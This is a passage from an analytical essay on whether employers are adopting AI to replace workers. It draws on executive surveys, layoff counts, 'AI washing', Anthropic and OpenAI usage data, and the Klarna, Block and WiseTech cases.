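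Executives have said they worry more about investing too little in AI than too much. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Both men had a reason to reassure shareholders that the spending was prudent. Still, their fear is plausible, because each runs a company that destroyed older businesses by adopting a new technology first.

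Defence demand explains much less. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share an older cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. At full value, these contracts together would equal about 1.3 per cent of what the four companies are spending in 2026 alone. Secret contracts could add to this, and governments that see AI as a matter of national security may help in other ways, for example by approving power stations faster.

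Some of the investment is probably speculative. An investor who plans to sell within a year needs other investors to stay enthusiastic, but doesn't need AI to replace anyone. That enthusiasm has begun to fade. Over the previous 12 months the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after investment, which was 70 per cent less than a year before. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of its market value after its October results. Jefferies noted that lenders were charging technology companies more and that insurance against those companies defaulting had become more expensive. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

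If Wood is right, the persistence test will finally apply to the industry's largest investments. Companies that spend to make money, or to keep up with rivals who are also cutting back, should spend less when credit becomes expensive and returns disappoint. Meta would be the most interesting exception, because Zuckerberg controls most of its votes and could keep building even if every other shareholder objected. But his stated aim is personal superintelligence, so continued spending at Meta would be evidence of commitment to AI without by itself showing that he wanted to replace anybody.

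## What employers report and what they do

Employers decide what happens to jobs once they have bought AI, and economists have begun asking them what they expect to do.

### What executives expect

The most careful recent survey is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They estimated how AI had changed employment at their own firm over the past three years and how it would change it over the next three.

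| | Firms using AI | Effect on jobs so far | Expected effect over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 65% | +0.07% | slightly negative |
| Australia | 59% | +0.32% | roughly balanced |
| All four | 69% | about zero | −0.7% |

More than 90 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment so far, and 63 per cent expected none in the next three years. On average, though, firms expected employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The same executives expected their firms' output to rise by 0.8 per cent.

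That average depends on a guess about the largest cuts. Executives chose from five ranges, and the economists counted every fall of more than 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent, so a firm that planned to halve its staff would count as losing 7.5 per cent. Only 8 per cent of firms expected a fall of more than 5 per cent, but if their cuts averaged 20 per cent, the average for all firms would be about −1.7 per cent instead of −0.7.

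The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank helped recruit the executives, whose forecasts of their own sales and hiring have been fairly accurate. Their forecasts about AI are probably less reliable. In early 2025, British firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.8 per cent, and less than a year later they expected a reduction of 1.4 per cent. American employees, answering the same questions, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

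The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 companies with a total of over 14 million workers in 55 economies. About 40 per cent expected to reduce their workforce by 2030 where AI could automate tasks, while about two-thirds planned to hire people with AI skills. In the four-country survey, only 26 per cent expected any fall in employment. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Forum's employers were bigger and were looking further ahead, and a company that shrinks one department can still expand another.

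### Expecting fewer staff and wanting fewer

Yotzov and colleagues asked about AI's effects, so an executive who bought it to cut staff could give the same answer as one who bought it to serve customers faster. The Forum came closer to asking about plans, but it didn't ask whether the company adopted AI to have fewer staff.

In a 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 people in 105 countries by McKinsey, a consulting firm, 80 per cent said their company wanted AI to make it more efficient, but only 32 per cent expected its workforce to shrink by 3 per cent or more in the coming year. Many companies therefore seem to want efficiency without expecting large job cuts soon. But a manager who wanted fewer staff would probably also choose efficiency as an objective.

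Some British firms that expected their staff numbers to fall also told the researchers that about two-thirds of the fall would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Companies that use Anthropic's models describe the same pattern. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 of the company's American business customers. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from growing without adding the staff that growth would once have required, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

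One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an AI agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves. The first company seems to have replaced labour to save money. The second might only have wanted its executives to get answers sooner, in which case the lost analyst jobs were a side effect.

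*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose these companies for their variety, not to represent the whole economy. Anthropic also sells to them, and "few layoffs" is a convenient finding for a company that sells AI. But Faisal adds a less flattering finding, that contractors were losing work first, especially those overseas. A company that ends an overseas contract may truthfully report no layoffs.

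Junior staff have also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly wanted autonomy and judgement, which people usually acquire in junior jobs.

Studies of whole labour markets differ on how much AI has affected employment. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others which found that AI had reduced employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16 per cent, relative to other workers. They also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs or pay as of 2024.

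A hiring freeze is weak evidence of a company's motives. It spares the company severance pay, bad publicity and the unpleasantness of dismissing people, so both kind and secretive managers might prefer it. Amazon's internal plans for its warehouses also relied on a hiring freeze.

### Counting the layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if all the layoffs attributed to AI were in the United States, they would make up about 0.3 per cent of the total.

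The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out the reviewers and analysts whom Anthropic's customers never hired. Using its own model, which is meant to include such effects, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice as many.

Dong and Briggs also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. The layoff figure adds up announcements, while the construction figure compares employment with what it would probably have been otherwise, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. Construction jobs also end when a data centre opens, and a graphic designer who loses a job in New York can't easily become an electrician in Louisiana.

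Goldman expects larger job losses later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. An employer that does this is choosing a time when job cuts are cheapest or easiest to defend, which suggests calculation rather than an urgent wish to get rid of people. Sceptics quoted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) say that bosses keep people for reasons largely unrelated to output. If they are right, some managers want more staff than profit alone would justify.

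### AI washing

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI, as tracked by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, varies too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 announced cuts in 2025, about 5 per cent of the total, according to longform.social (2026). In May 2026 alone they blamed it for 38,579. By October the monthly figure had fallen by 97 per cent, to 1,265, although Lichtenberg reports that the share of American workplaces using AI was still rising.

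A few very large announcements can account for a month like May. Employers may also have become less willing to mention AI as public anger grew, just as executives at AI companies softened their forecasts that spring. The count depends on what companies choose to say, and the "AI washing" that Altman complained about would inflate it.

Companies have a good reason to cite AI when they cut jobs. Investors may punish a firm that admits it hired too many people or is losing customers, but reward one that claims to be modernising. In a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a careers website, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining cuts or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. Online polls like this are weak evidence. Yotzov and colleagues warn that as many as 80 per cent of people paid to answer surveys as executives can be impostors.

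Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies filing notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation contributed. By early 2026 about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none had ticked it. Some may have exaggerated AI's role to investors, and others may have hidden it from the state, since a company gains nothing by ticking the box and might attract politicians' attention.

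Amazon gave mixed explanations for cutting 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025. Its head of human resources wrote to staff about how quickly AI was changing business. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cut was "not even really AI-driven, not right now", and that the reason was culture. It is therefore unclear whether these jobs should be counted as AI layoffs.

A company can also be sincere about AI but wrong about what it can do. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried to cut 45 call-centre jobs on the grounds that its voice bot had reduced calls, according to the Australian finance site Switzer. The bank's union said that calls were increasing and that managers were answering phones to keep up. The bank reversed the decision in August, apologised and admitted that the jobs were not redundant.

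Many companies have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later. AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026) summarises a Harvard Business Review investigation in which Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025. Sixty per cent said their organisation had already reduced its headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent said it had made large reductions because of AI it had put to use.

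These results are hard to reconcile with the four-country survey, in which nine firms in ten reported no effect on jobs. The executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's study may have worked for much larger companies, and some may have given AI as the reason for cuts that had several causes. But if even part of the 60 per cent figure is right, many firms are cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Such cuts are stronger evidence of an intention to replace labour than cuts that follow a successful trial, because the technology has not yet made the workers unnecessary, though the firms still expect to save money.

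Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI without using AI to do the work. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (Lichtenberg). A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for a data centre has chosen to spend money on machines instead of those employees, but it might have made the same cut to pay for a new factory.

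### How people use the models

Records of what people ask AI to do avoid some of these problems, because users aren't trying to impress investors. The most detailed records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's model.

To produce the Index, Anthropic has a model read anonymised conversations and sort them into five types. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little discussion. In a feedback loop, Claude does the task and the user mainly reports back, for example by asking for a more casual tone. Anthropic counts both as automation. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check their work.

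| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app, January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| Claude app, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| Claude app, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Business interface, August 2025 | 77% | 12% |

The figures for the app come from Anthropic's January 2026 report. Augmentation rose slightly again, to 53 per cent, in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Automation overtook it only briefly, in the summer of 2025, so the app's users do not seem to be moving steadily towards handing everything over to AI. But Anthropic's March report classed 42 per cent of the February conversations as personal and 12 per cent as coursework. Fewer than half were about work, and the rest are not evidence that AI is replacing workers.

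The last row covers the application programming interface (API), through which a company's software sends requests to Claude. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic says that a business typically supplies the information, Claude does the task, and the result goes straight to a customer or into another program. Suppose the insurer's system sends each new claim to Claude and receives a recommended payment. Anthropic would see a directive request with no human in it, but not whether a claims handler then checked the recommendation or whether the insurer had dismissed all its handlers.

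The API figures are also hard to compare over time. PPC Land attributes a sharp fall in automation in the February 2026 API data to a change in how the workflows are classified, so the fall may not mean that businesses were bringing people back. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made up a large share of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests that the Index labels separately.

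The latest edition, from June 2026, gives no overall split between automation and augmentation. Anthropic instead rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the app. Most of that gap arises because people delegate more of the same task there. To write a blog post, a typical user goes back and forth with Claude 13 times in the app but gives a single instruction in Claude Code.

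For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. They may be right, if handing over dull tasks makes them more productive. But they chose what to delegate, and the junior colleagues whose jobs they thought most at risk may not be able to. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing their job within a year.

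In a similar study published by OpenAI, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages from consumer accounts into those that asked for information or advice (49 per cent), those that asked ChatGPT to do a task (40 per cent) and those that expressed something (11 per cent). Among messages about work, 56 per cent asked ChatGPT to do a task. These categories don't match Anthropic's, since a person who asks for a draft may spend an hour rewriting it.

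Usage records and layoffs can show what a firm has done and sometimes what it plans, but not its ultimate aim. Following a company until something goes wrong can help provide evidence of that aim.

### Klarna brings some people back

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to the company's profits that year. Most of its agents worked for outsourcing companies, so few of the job losses would appear as layoffs at Klarna.

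Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, stopped almost all hiring in 2023 and let the number fall as 15 to 20 per cent of employees left each year. He credited AI with much of the reduction. In December 2024 he said AI could already do all the jobs that people do. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so he had a reason to present it as an AI company.

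In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting agents, such as students and people in rural areas, who could work from home and choose their hours. He promised that customers would always be able to speak to a human.

The first trial involved only two agents, and Klarna kept the assistant, though many headlines described a U-turn. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. By then the company had fewer than 3,000 employees.

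On the persistence test, Klarna therefore backed down, but only where replacing people had stopped paying. It brought people back for conversations that the assistant handled badly and kept automating the rest, as a board that wanted savings would. An owner who wanted a company without employees would have put up with the complaints. Siemiatkowski clearly intended to replace labour, and his retreat suggests that he intended it as a way to save money. But automation as a whole kept saving money, so nobody knows whether he would have abandoned it otherwise.

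### Block cuts almost half its staff

Block, the American company behind Square's payment terminals and Cash App, announced layoffs in February 2026 that would reduce its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. longform.social describes the cuts as part of a shift to an "intelligence-native" model. Jack Dorsey, Block's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller and flatter teams, had changed what it meant to run a company. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

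It is natural to suspect Block of AI washing, meaning that it blamed AI for cuts it made for other reasons. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and grew very quickly during the pandemic, so even after the cut it was about 50 per cent larger than in 2019. Dorsey admitted on X that the company had hired too many people because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Block's shares rose by more than 20 per cent after the announcement, which shows how well investors can reward a company for attributing job cuts to AI.

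Some evidence also suggests that Dorsey meant it. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he could have used AI as an excuse, but he told staff that he was not trying to replace people with it. He may have changed his mind as the tools improved, noticed how investors were treating other companies that mentioned AI, or both.

Duff's check gives a clearer answer for Block than for many employers. Dorsey wanted a much smaller company, and his plan would have failed if all 4,000 people had stayed, so the job losses were not a side effect. His reasons for wanting this are less certain. He spoke about speed and flat teams as well as AI, and a founder might prefer a small organisation even if it earned slightly less.

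Investors rewarded Block's cut immediately, so the persistence test did not yet apply when Dorsey announced it. It would apply if the remaining teams fell behind on products or customers began to leave, because Dorsey would then have to decide whether to rehire, as Klarna did on a small scale.

WiseTech Global, an Australian logistics software company, may provide a slower version of the same test. In February 2026 it announced about 2,000 job cuts over two years as part of a "deep AI transformation", cutting its product, development and customer service teams by up to half (Switzer). WiseTech set the target before it could know how well AI would do the work. If it finds partway through that AI can't do enough of the work, its directors will have to either cut fewer jobs or leave some work undone.
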